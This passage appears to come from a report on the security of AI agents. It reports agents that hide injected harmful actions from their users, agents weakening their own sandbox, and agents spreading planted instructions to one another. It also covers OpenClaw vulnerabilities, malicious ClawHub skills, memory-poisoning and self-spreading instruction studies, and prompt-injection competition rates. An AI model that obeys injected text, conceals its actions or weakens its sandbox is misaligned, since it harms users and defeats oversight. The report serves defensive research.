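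OpenClaw, which the unauthorised Cline release installed, is a personal agent that people run on their own computers. Its developers launched it in November 2025, according to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*, and it spread quickly in early 2026. It was previously called Clawdbot, then Moltbot. OpenClaw can run commands on the computer and work through the user's messaging apps and other accounts, so it combines every layer in the table.

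Users manage OpenClaw through a control panel in a web browser. By default, the panel accepts connections only from the same machine, and the documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for access from elsewhere. Many people put the panel directly on the internet anyway. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 exposed installations on January 31, 2026, found by searching the company's scans for the titles of the control panel's web page. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* reports that the security company Bitsight observed more than 30,000 between January 27 and February 8. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that another company, SecurityScorecard, then counted 40,214 at 28,663 internet addresses, and that the total was still rising.

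These figures do not form a reliable trend because the companies used different methods. Censys used a more detailed way of recognising the software and found 63,070 live installations on March 31. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) describes that count as a sharp fall since February, although it is higher than any of the counts above.

eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* points out that most of the installations in Censys' January count still required an access token, so an exposed control panel is not necessarily open to everyone. But a token gives little protection if a flaw in the software lets attackers steal or bypass it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 installations as vulnerable to remote code execution, so an attacker could run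 programs on the machine from elsewhere.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that SecurityScorecard found 63% of installations vulnerable, but SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* gives 35.4%. The company linked 549 exposed installations to earlier breaches, but this does not show that anyone broke in through OpenClaw. It concluded that the immediate danger came from exposed systems with broad access rather than from agents acting on their own.

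Attackers started looking for these systems. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which runs decoy servers to record attacks, logged 52 requests for files belonging to OpenClaw and other AI tools between March 10 and April 13, 2026.

### A link that could take over OpenClaw

In late January 2026, researchers at the security company DepthFirst found CVE-2026-25253, a flaw in OpenClaw's control panel. The panel could take the address of the OpenClaw program from a web link, then automatically connect to that address and send the user's access token. An attacker could get the token by persuading the user to click a link containing the attacker's own address, even if the user had kept the control panel off the internet.

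With the token, the attacker could log in to the victim's OpenClaw, change its sandbox and tool settings, and run commands on the computer. OSV's *OpenClaw/Clawdbot has 1-Click RCE via Authentication Token Exfiltration From gatewayUrl* (2026) explains that the attack worked even if OpenClaw accepted only local connections, because the attacker could connect through the victim's browser. OSV rates the severity at 8.8 out of 10.

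OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.1.29, which asks the user to confirm a new address before connecting. MITRE's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the official catalogue entry, includes a February 3 assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The assessment lists a working demonstration but no attacks on real users.

Later advisories describe flaws that could let the model misuse the surrounding software. In April, OpenClaw disclosed that an injected instruction could make the model change protected settings, including the sandbox, add-ons and MCP connections. The changes would remain after the session ended and could weaken the sandbox meant to contain the agent. The agent needed access to an owner-only tool, and GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* (2026) rates the severity as medium.

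OpenClaw continues to trust logged-in operators and installed plugins unless they cross a separate security boundary, such as a sandbox, according to GitLab Advisory Database's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026), a July advisory about another flaw. This approach is common for software that people run on their own computers, but it makes the choice of what to install very important.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

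OpenClaw users can get skills from ClawHub, a marketplace where other people publish them. The security company Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills there at the start of February and found that 341, or 12%, were malicious. An OpenClaw agent helped with the audit, and the researcher Oren Yomtov verified each finding.

Koi attributed 335 of the malicious skills to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills were presented as tools for tasks such as summarising YouTube videos or tracking cryptocurrency wallets, but their instructions told users to install another program first, which was malware. On Macs, according to The Hacker News (2026), the malware was Atomic Stealer, which steals passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency. The attack relied on social engineering, so it could succeed without fooling the model. Koi also found two skills that hid a back door inside working code, and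 a supposed weather tool that stole credentials from OpenClaw's settings.

By February 16, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, but the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen to about 8%. Bitdefender, another security company, found that about 17% of the skills it analysed in the marketplace's first few weeks were malicious. None of these figures measures how many people installed a malicious skill, and one attacker can publish hundreds of near-copies.

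OpenClaw's creator first responded by letting users report suspicious skills, according to Secure Blink. ClawHub then started scanning skills with ClawScan and VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. In June, it announced further screening with NVIDIA.

The scanners still missed some malicious skills. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied the marketplace from February to May and found five that users could still download:

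- Two used the same trick as ClawHavoc to install malware. Their author published them on May 17.
- One contained a file with 22 megabytes of filler, which made it too large for many scanners to process. JFrog had reported it in March, but it was still available in mid-May.
- One gave financial advice and told the agent to always use the publisher's referral links.
- One had agents pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet before the launch of a new token, so the operator could buy the token cheaply first.

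ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them. The last two are particularly hard for a malware scanner to catch, because the harm comes from instructions in ordinary language. Recommending a bank account can be legitimate, so the scanner would have to detect that the skill's purpose was to earn money for its publisher at the user's expense. The financial skill also downloaded its list of about 60 products each time it ran, so the publisher could change the recommendations after users had installed it, much as Invariant Labs changed a tool's description after approval.

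### How an instruction survives in memory

Most prompt injections stop working when the conversation ends, because the model no longer receives the attacker's text. An injection can last much longer if the agent saves that text. OpenClaw keeps its memory in plain text files that the agent can edit, including SOUL.md, which contains the agent's personality and standing instructions, and MEMORY.md, which contains long-term notes. OpenClaw adds some of these files to the prompt in later sessions.

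This gives an attacker a way to influence sessions in which the user never opens anything from a stranger:

1. The attacker sends an email containing a false claim about the user, such as a preference for a particular payment service, and gets the agent to remember it.
2. While summarising the inbox, the agent writes the claim in a memory file.
3. The session ends, and the user may delete the email.
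4. Days later, the user asks for help with a payment. The software adds the memory file to the prompt, and the agent recommends the attacker's choice.

By the last step, nothing in the prompt shows that a stranger wrote the claim. The model receives it as part of the agent's stored information about its user. Security researchers call this memory poisoning, and the CoSnitch attack on Copilot used it too.

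Some businesses already try to influence assistants this way. AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions* reports that in early 2026, Microsoft found more than 50 examples from 31 companies during a 60-day review of web links in emails. Microsoft called the technique AI Recommendation Poisoning. The count covers attempts, so it does not show how many assistants stored the text or how many users followed the resulting advice.

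### Poisoned memories in tests

In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether one email could carry out the whole attack. They gave agents invented users, a working email server and an inbox with one malicious message among ordinary ones. The attack counted as a success only if the agent saved a false memory, didn't mention it to the user, and behaved differently in a new session as a result.

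The researchers trained a language model to write the emails. It practised against a local imitation of a personal agent and received a reward when the agent stored the false memory without telling the user. During the final test, it had one attempt per case and could not see how the agent responded. The table gives the success rates across 56 cases that the researchers had not used in training. Agents checked email either in the background on a schedule or because the user had just asked.

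| Model | Background check | User's request |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 75.0% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% |

Five simpler kinds of injection, which the researchers wrote by hand, never succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Checks that ran in the background were more dangerous because the user often saw no reply that might reveal the attack. MiniMax-M2.5 did unusually well when the user had asked for the check, because it often revealed the attack by showing the user its reasoning. It was not much better at rejecting the email, and it stored the false memory 98.2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues warn that such attacks may become harder to notice as agents learn to work without describing each step.

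Existing defences helped only partly. A detector that examined each email missed about 92% of the malicious ones. A system that reviewed the agent's full record of actions missed 93% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40% of those on an agent built with Anthropic's software. A model trained to ignore instructions in outside content still stored the false memory in 49% of cases.

Asking the agent to report what it had checked and done worked much better at exposing the attack. With this request, the attack's success rate against OpenClaw fell from 75.0% to 1.8% with GPT-5.4 and from 48.2% to 23.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. However, OpenClaw still saved the false memory in 68% of cases, so the user would have to read the report and then remove the memory.

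The experiments began with the email already in the inbox, though a spam filter might have stopped some of these emails. They also did not test whether a false memory would fade over weeks of normal use. But the problem extends beyond these six models. *Hidden in Memory*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested false memories planted through documents, web pages and code repositories. GPT-5.5 stored them in up to 99.8% of cases. Storing a false memory is only the first stage of an attack, so this figure is not comparable with the success rates in the table.

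As of April 2026, Chu's survey had found no benchmark that measured attacks lasting across sessions, so developers who relied on the usual tests would have had little warning of these results.

### Instructions that spread between agents

A saved instruction can also tell an agent to pass it on to other agents. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Mind Viruses*, using a setup based on OpenClaw. Each agent had its own sandbox, a memory file and a SOUL.md file, whose contents went into the system prompt. Two agents met, exchanged messages and then lost their conversation history, so an instruction could survive only in their files. The researchers then paired the newly infected agents with fresh ones to see whether the instruction would spread further.

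They used a language model to revise the instruction over many rounds, keeping the versions that spread best, and then placed it in the first agent's SOUL.md file. Four instructions told agents to do specific tasks, ranging from creating an advertisement for a cryptocurrency to deleting files in the user's home directory. All four spread between agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash.

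Agents that had saved the instruction in SOUL.md infected the next agent in 55% of meetings, compared with 17% for agents that had saved it in an ordinary file. When agents in the second group failed, it was usually because they did not try to pass the instruction on. The instruction was not in their system prompt, so they often missed or dismissed the file.

If each infected agent meets *n* others and infects each with probability *p*, it infects *n* × *p* agents on average. The instruction spreads widely when this number is greater than 1. At a rate of 55%, an agent needs to meet two others for that to happen, while at 17% it needs to meet six. This calculation assumes the rates stay the same and every meeting is with an uninfected agent.

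Resistance varied between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune in this test, and the first agent removed the instruction from its own file and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was highly resistant. GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers have ties to Anthropic, so they have an interest in Sonnet's result, although they also report Haiku's weakness.

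Agents with a coding task were less likely to spread the instruction, mainly because the work distracted them. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to SOUL.md stopped all transmission, even when the researchers tried to develop text that could get past it. Some agents with the warning persuaded infected agents to remove the instruction.

The warning may be less useful against a poisoned memory that is not designed to spread. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the stored text was a false fact or preference, which looks much like the notes an agent is supposed to keep.

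Spreading through a social network was also much harder than spreading through private messages. The researchers built a local imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and their usual method produced no instruction that spread successfully there. Agents were more suspicious of public posts, and their reposts weakened the original text. One version spread moderately well among Gemini 3 Flash agents, but it relied on a conventional malicious script that overwrote SOUL.md directly. Papadopoulos and colleagues also examined the real Moltbook and found several attempts to spread instructions this way, but no evidence that any had been very successful.

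Preventing agents from editing SOUL.md would block the most effective route in these experiments, but it would also make them less able to adapt to their users. It would not stop memory poisoning in general. When Zhang and colleagues replaced OpenClaw's memory files with a searchable database, their attack still succeeded in 85.7% of background checks. They recommend that agents record where each memory came from and ask the user before saving sensitive ones. That record would also let people remove every memory that came from a malicious email after discovering it.

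## How often agents are hijacked: a competition against 13 models, and counts from the open web

In most of the attacks described so far, researchers picked a target and kept trying until something worked. These demonstrations show that agents can fail, but not how often an attacker would succeed. Researchers can estimate that by having many people attack many models under the same rules, although the success rate they get is for artificial conditions. They can also search the web for injections that other people have already placed there, which finds real attempts but rarely shows whether any of them worked.

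### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

In March 2026, the security company Gray Swan published the results of a public competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made 271,588 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models, and that 8,648 succeeded. The competition lasted three weeks and offered $40,000 in prizes. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, helped design it. CAISI, the institute's US counterpart, advised on the scoring.

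The competition had 41 scenarios. In 18 of them the agent used tools for tasks such as shopping or home automation, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a computer by looking at screenshots and clicking. Each scenario combined an ordinary user request, a place where an attacker could plausibly write, and a harmful action the attacker tried to trigger. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls part of a marketing email in the inbox. The attacker wants the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

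To succeed, an attack had to make the agent carry out the harmful action and hide this from the user in its final answer. Dziemian and colleagues required the agent to hide the action because people tend to read an agent's answer rather than the long record of its actions. If the answer looks normal, the user has no reason to undo the damage.

Ordinary code checked the first condition by comparing the agent's actions with the harmful one. A language model judged the second by scoring the final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, such as whether the answer revealed the injection. The attack passed only if every score cleared a threshold of 7. Seven scenarios checked only the action and two checked only the answer, so not every success in the total was hidden.

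Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, and they submitted 67,634 attacks. The published rates count every attempt, so the 8,648 successes come to 3.2%. Counting only submissions would give 12.8%. The success rate in an earlier Gray Swan contest also depends heavily on what is counted. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, describes the result both as a 100% attack success rate and as one violation every 25 chats, which is 4%.

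### Results for the 13 models

Participants managed to hijack every model. The rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two other Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had rates of 1.0% and 1.3%. The gap was also wide when Dziemian and colleagues counted the scenarios in which at least one attack had worked. That happened in all 37 of the main scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in 13 for Claude Opus 4.5. (The other four scenarios belonged to a trial round, which the published rates leave out.)

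All of these figures count only attempts in which the agent also hid the harmful action, so they are lower than the rates of harmful action alone, which matter more to someone whose agent has just deleted a file. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about 53% of those cases, which gives 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 hid the action in only 24% of such cases, so its 0.5% figure implies that it carried out the action in roughly 2% of attempts.

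Agents that used tools were the easiest to hijack, at 4.8% of attempts, compared with 3.1% for computer use and 2.5% for coding. The lower rate for coding may not mean that coding agents are safer. Gray Swan built the coding scenarios from records of real coding sessions, while some of the other scenarios used simulated tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that models may have seen material similar to the coding scenarios in their safety training.

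Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed the competition and commented on its design. But the design made it hard to favour Anthropic's models. Participants saw random labels instead of the models' names, and most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Dziemian and colleagues compared how often each model was hijacked with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Models with higher scores tended to be slightly harder to hijack (a correlation of −0.31), but with only 13 models this could easily be chance (*p* = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, both scored around 85% on the science test, yet their hijacking rates were 8.5% and 4.8%. The developer's training methods seem to matter more than capability.

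Among much smaller models, less capable ones may even be harder to hijack. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that Google's Gemma3-4B was harder to hijack than Alibaba's Qwen3-4B but worse at ordinary tasks. An agent that often fails to carry out its user's instructions may also fail to carry out an attacker's.

### Attacks that work on several models

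After the competition, Gray Swan selected 2,679 successful attacks and reran them on all 13 models and two others. Attacks that had beaten a well-defended model usually worked on the others. Of the 44 selected attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% worked on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten less well-defended models seldom worked on well-defended ones. None of those that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

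Dziemian and colleagues think that an attack that gets past strong training must exploit a more basic weakness in how models follow instructions, and that other models share this weakness. The evidence is limited, because 44 attacks is a small sample and participants could adapt a text that had worked on one model for use on another.

Some attacks needed little adapting. One participant contributed 63 nearly identical texts that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker with such a template would need to know little about each new target.

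Hofer and colleagues also found that computer-generated attacks transfer poorly from weak models to strong ones. They optimised strings of text against the open-weight Qwen3-4B and then tried them on other models. The strings kept much of their effect on larger Qwen models but worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. An attacker therefore can't simply practise on a free model, and a developer who tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones will get a misleadingly good result.

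An attack that worked once did not always work again on the same model, because a model's output is partly random. Gray Swan could test each attack only once per model during the competition, so a recorded success may have been luck.

### Why the rates are an upper bound, and in what sense

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, in which the attacker plants one text and the agent responds once. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing the injection, knew exactly which action the agent had to take, and could see which tools it had already used. Someone sending a malicious email would have to guess most of this. Gray Swan also asked companies to switch off any extra filters around their models, and those filters might have stopped some attacks in a real product.

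In another sense the rates are too low to be an upper bound, because they average everyone's attempts, including experiments that had little chance of working. An attacker who starts with a text that has already worked can do much better. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks, in which a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5, about nine times the model's rate in the Arena. The competition also excluded attacks that unfold over several exchanges, which might succeed more often.

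### Reasoning switched off

Many current models can reason before they act by writing out intermediate steps, which the user may not see. Some models in the competition lacked this ability, so Gray Swan switched it off in most of the others to make the contest fairer. Reasoning stayed on in Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The comparison between the best and worst models is therefore between Opus 4.5 without reasoning and Gemini 2.5 Pro with it.

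Dziemian and colleagues could test the effect of reasoning directly only on Kimi K2. When they reran the collected attacks, 35% worked with reasoning off and 30% with it on. Results in a later Anthropic system card, for Claude Fable 5.1, were more mixed. In tests where the agent operated a computer, reasoning cut the attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 from 3.6% to 0.2%. In one coding test, it halved the rate against Claude Sonnet 5, from 40% to 19%, but raised the rate against Opus 5 from 85% to 91%. Anthropic also disclosed that Gray Swan's runs labelled "without thinking" for Anthropic's Claude 5 models in earlier system cards had used reasoning, so those comparisons are unreliable.

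Some of the Arena's rates would probably have been lower with reasoning turned on, but no single correction applies. Reasoning may also change which attacks work best. The most successful kind of attack in the competition imitated a model's own reasoning, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models recognise their own reasoning partly by its style. Dziemian and colleagues do not know whether it would work as well on a model that is also producing real reasoning.

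### Later rounds

All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier. Gray Swan has kept running competitions and turns the best attacks into the 15-attempt benchmark that OpenAI and Anthropic have both used. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) quotes figures that Anthropic published in July 2026. The Fable 5.1 system card has results from a later edition of the benchmark, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks.

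| Edition | Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark | Not given | 16.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| Later in 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Later in 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% |
| Later in 2026 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Not given | 9.2% |

Rates from different editions of the benchmark can't be compared. Claude Opus 5 appears in both editions, and its rate for 15 attempts more than doubled in the later one, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. This time, Anthropic's safety filters also passed some requests to an older model, as they do for customers. Anthropic found that this made little difference to the benchmark's results, so the new attacks probably account for most of the increase.

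Within an edition, the gap between developers is large. In the later edition, most models from other companies had rates between 24% and 53% for 15 attempts. Anthropic published these figures, but Gray Swan ran the tests. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against prompt injection, while the other companies' models may have had such protections switched on.

People wrote these attacks for older models, whereas CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* calls for tests that keep adapting, as real attackers do. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, does adapt. It made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios, and 2.7% of its attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks, and 91% of that version's attempts succeeded in the same 40 scenarios.

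Anthropic considers the stronger attacker unrealistic because Gray Swan had trained it on the same scenarios used in the test. That is a good reason not to treat 91% as a forecast. But the same model looked safe against one attacker and almost defenceless against another, so its low benchmark score depends on the attacker as well as the model. The protections Anthropic adds in its products reduced the 91% to 18%.

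A long run of failed attacks should be interpreted as cautiously as the zero in Anthropic's browser tests. Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts to attack an AI assistant failed, and warned that this doesn't guarantee a more sophisticated attack would fail too. He agreed that the way developers train their models now makes attacks much harder, but still advised against using an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage.

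### What repetition does to a small rate

A rate of 0.5% sounds low, but an attacker can try more than once. By the formula for independent attempts, 100 attempts at Claude Opus 4.5's rate in the Arena would succeed at least once about 39% of the time:

1 − 0.995<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.39

At Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 8.5%, ten attempts would be enough to reach about 59%:

1 − 0.915<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.59

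As in CAISI's test with 25 repetitions, the measured results are lower than the formula predicts. The table uses figures from Schneier and The Decoder, and a result VentureBeat reported for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
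| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The formula is inaccurate because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks on an agent succeed 0.5% of the time on average, but never succeed on half of its tasks and succeed 1% of the time on the other half. After 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task, the chance of at least one success is about 32%, not the 39% the formula gives. If attacks instead always succeed on one task in 200 and never on the rest, the average is still 0.5%, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task are no more likely to produce a success than one attempt.

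The Arena's results fit this explanation. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, or roughly 324 for each of the 37 scenarios if spread evenly. With an independent 0.5% chance per attempt, they should have succeeded at least once in about 30 scenarios, but they succeeded in 13. Some of the shortfall may come from participants concentrating on favourite scenarios, but much of it probably reflects scenarios in which the model was very hard to fool.

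Two attack methods can have similar average success rates even if one works in many more situations. Hofer and colleagues had GPT-5 write attacks against agents that also ran on GPT-5. Attacks tailored to a single task succeeded in 4.5% of runs, and general-purpose attacks in 4.7%. But the tailored attacks worked at least once on only about 14% of the combinations of user task and attacker's goal, compared with 30% for the general-purpose attacks.

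But a person who sees each failure can improve the next attempt, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. In the Arena, successes against most models accumulated at a fairly steady pace, with some sharper rises when participants seem to have found a template that worked widely. Outside a contest, repeated attempts on one person's agent would also give the user or the service provider more chances to notice them.

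An attacker who sends the same email to many people does not have this problem. If the average chance of success is 0.5%, 1,000 emails will hijack five agents on average, whether or not the outcomes are independent. Independence affects only how much the number varies around that average. If all 1,000 people use the same model, the attack may hijack none of their agents or a large number of them.

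### Covert and overt success

The Arena counted mainly attacks that stayed hidden, while most other tests count any attack in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, August 2026) proposed reporting both counts. It defines a successful attack as covert if the agent's final answer does not reveal it, and overt if the answer gives the user a chance to notice. The ordinary attack success rate is the sum of the covert and overt rates.

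Lee and colleagues tested four models on AgentDojo, a widely used collection of simulated tasks in banking, travel, office work and messaging. They used the language model GPT-4o to judge whether each answer revealed the attack. The table shows the results for the existing attack that stayed hidden best in their comparison, and for one they designed to be covert. None of the models had extra defences.

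| Model | Existing attack: all successes | Existing attack: covert | New attack: all successes | New attack: covert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 37.6% | 29.7% | 55.4% | 36.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22.0% | 11.8% | 32.5% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.6% | 9.8% | 38.5% | 17.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 41.8% | 34.7% | 47.8% | 38.5% |

Even with the existing attack, between half and five-sixths of the successes were covert. This proportion depends heavily on the attack, so a success rate alone doesn't show how often an attack goes unrevealed. A third method succeeded against Llama-3.3-70B about as often as the new one, at 32.1%, but the agent's answer revealed nearly all of those successes, and only 2.6% of runs were covert.

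An attack could stay hidden even if the agent did not intend to deceive anyone. Lee and colleagues examined 2,087 successful attacks and found that agents' final answers tended to describe whatever they had done last. When an agent did the user's task last, its answer often left out the injected action.

A defence can stop most attacks and still let hidden ones through. One defence checked whether each tool call served the user's request. It cut the new attack's success rate against Qwen3-235B from 55.4% to 11.2%, but covert successes still made up 10.8% of runs, so the user would have learned of almost none of the remaining successes. The models in this study are old, and the rates would be different on current ones. But developers could report separate success rates for overt and covert attacks on any model. Users need to know both, because an overt attack can still do damage, though the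 user may be able to cancel a payment or change a password in time.

### Why some studies report rates above 50%

Some studies report much higher rates than the Arena. Counting overt successes explains part of the gap, but the choice of model usually explains more. Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, tested nine open-weight models on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Attackers hijacked them in 82% to 100% of cases, including every case for three of the models. All nine were small by current standards. The largest had 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and several had fewer than 10 billion.

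Hofer and colleagues found that the same attacker succeeded much more often against some models than others. When GPT-5 wrote the attacks, about 45% of runs against Qwen3-4B succeeded, compared with about 5% against GPT-5.

Attack success rates also depend on the task. The tailored attacks against Qwen3-4B worked in about two-thirds of runs in a simulated messaging service, but far less often in office tasks such as email and calendars. Zhu and colleagues tested only banking tasks, so their rates may not apply to other kinds of work.

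Choosing the attacks in advance can also produce high rates. When Gray Swan reran its collected attacks, 53% worked on Qwen3 VL 235B. Every attack in that collection had already succeeded against at least one model, so the 53% isn't comparable with the Arena's 0.5% to 8.5%, which also count the attacks that failed. Shade's 91% against Claude Opus 5 is high for a similar reason.

Some studies count the tasks in which an attack succeeded at least once instead of counting individual attempts, which can give a much higher rate. In Anthropic's tests, the weaker version of Shade succeeded in 2.7% of its attempts against Opus 5, but it succeeded at least once in 27 of the 40 scenarios, or 68%.

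### Injections on the public web

None of these tests show how often people attack agents in practice. In April 2026, Google published a survey of injections on public web pages. It used Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. The researchers searched for phrases common in injections, then used Google's Gemini model to classify whether each suspicious passage belonged to the page's normal content. People checked the results.

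Most of the pages that a simple search found were articles and research papers about prompt injection, so the search would have been useless on its own. The real injections were mostly harmless or self-interested. Some were pranks that told an AI assistant to change its tone. Others asked assistants to recommend a business or tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by sending them to a page that never finished loading.

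A few pages tried to steal data, and others tried to make the agent delete its user's files. Google considered these attempts crude and thought the file deletion was unlikely to work. Most seemed to come from individual website owners who were experimenting or playing pranks.

Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no totals, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands. The scan missed most social media, anything behind a login, and injections that used unfamiliar wording. It could not cover private email, which carried the attackers' text to Copilot in EchoLeak.

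In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, researchers outside Google (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. A few templates accounted for most of the injections. About 70% were in parts of a page that browsers do not display, such as code comments, so they were presumably meant for machines to read.

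Many of these injections have purposes other than attacking users. Some are notices telling AI companies not to copy a site's content, or traps that reveal whether a visitor is a bot. Others are meant to protect or damage someone's reputation, or to influence software that screens job applicants.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested the instructions they had found on 13 models. In 5,200 experiments, the highest compliance rate was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text. Compliance was lower when the page kept its structure, perhaps because the structure showed that the instruction came from a comment or a hidden element.

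As a rough estimate for ordinary browsing, if one page in 100,000 contains an injection and a weak model follows 8% of them, an agent that opened pages at random would follow an injection less than once in a million pages. But agents do not open pages at random, and serious attackers put their text where a particular agent will read it, as in the Cline case, where one GitHub issue was enough.

### Rising detections and criminal use

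Check Point, a security company, reported a fivefold rise in prompt injection between March and May 2026, far steeper than the growth Google had found over the winter. The starting level could still have been low, since growth from 20 cases to 100 is also fivefold. A security company can also detect more attacks because it has more customers, its customers use more agents, or its detector has improved. In most cases, a detection means that the product recognised the text of an attack, possibly before any agent acted on it, and not that the attack succeeded.

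There is little public evidence that criminals routinely use prompt injection. Google looked for the data-theft methods that security researchers had published in 2025 and found no significant use of them, so it concluded that attackers had not yet adopted that research on a large scale. The most professional injection it described was marketing, apparently produced by an automated program for improving search rankings. The few templates that Khodayari and colleagues found repeatedly could also come from software or from people copying one another.

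Google expects this to change, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers have begun using agents to automate their own work. The attacks on Trivy's users and on Cline suggest that some attackers already see coding agents as a way to steal credentials. But two cases are too few to show a trend, and the Trivy extension did not need prompt injection.

### Why company surveys cannot supply an incident rate

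Calculating an incident rate would require the number of harmful hijackings and the number of tasks agents performed. The web surveys count attempts and security companies count detections, so neither shows how many hijackings caused harm. The task counts are mostly in the private records of the companies that run the agents.

Surveys that ask businesses whether they have had an AI security incident do not fill the gap, because they give a percentage of companies, and a company that ran one agent for a week counts the same as one that ran thousands all year. Respondents may also define an incident differently. One may include an injection that a filter blocked, while another reports only stolen data. Some will include an employee pasting a confidential file into a chatbot, which involves no attacker. Companies that have had incidents may be more willing to answer, or less willing to admit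 them.

Concealment makes the problem worse, because companies can report only the incidents they notice. In the Arena, Gemini 2.5 Pro hid more than half of its harmful actions. If hijackings in real companies are hidden as often, even an honest and careful respondent would miss many of them, and a company with good monitoring would appear to have more incidents than one without monitoring.

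## CaMeL and other designs that limit what injected text can do

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers from several AI labs tested twelve published defences and found that most failed against attackers who adapted to them. Training and classifiers make injections less likely to work, but a determined attacker can keep looking for one that works. Some researchers have therefore designed agents whose software limits the damage even when a model follows an injected instruction.

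The best known of these designs is CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described it in the Google DeepMind paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) called it the first credible defence he had seen that did not simply add more AI.

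### How CaMeL works

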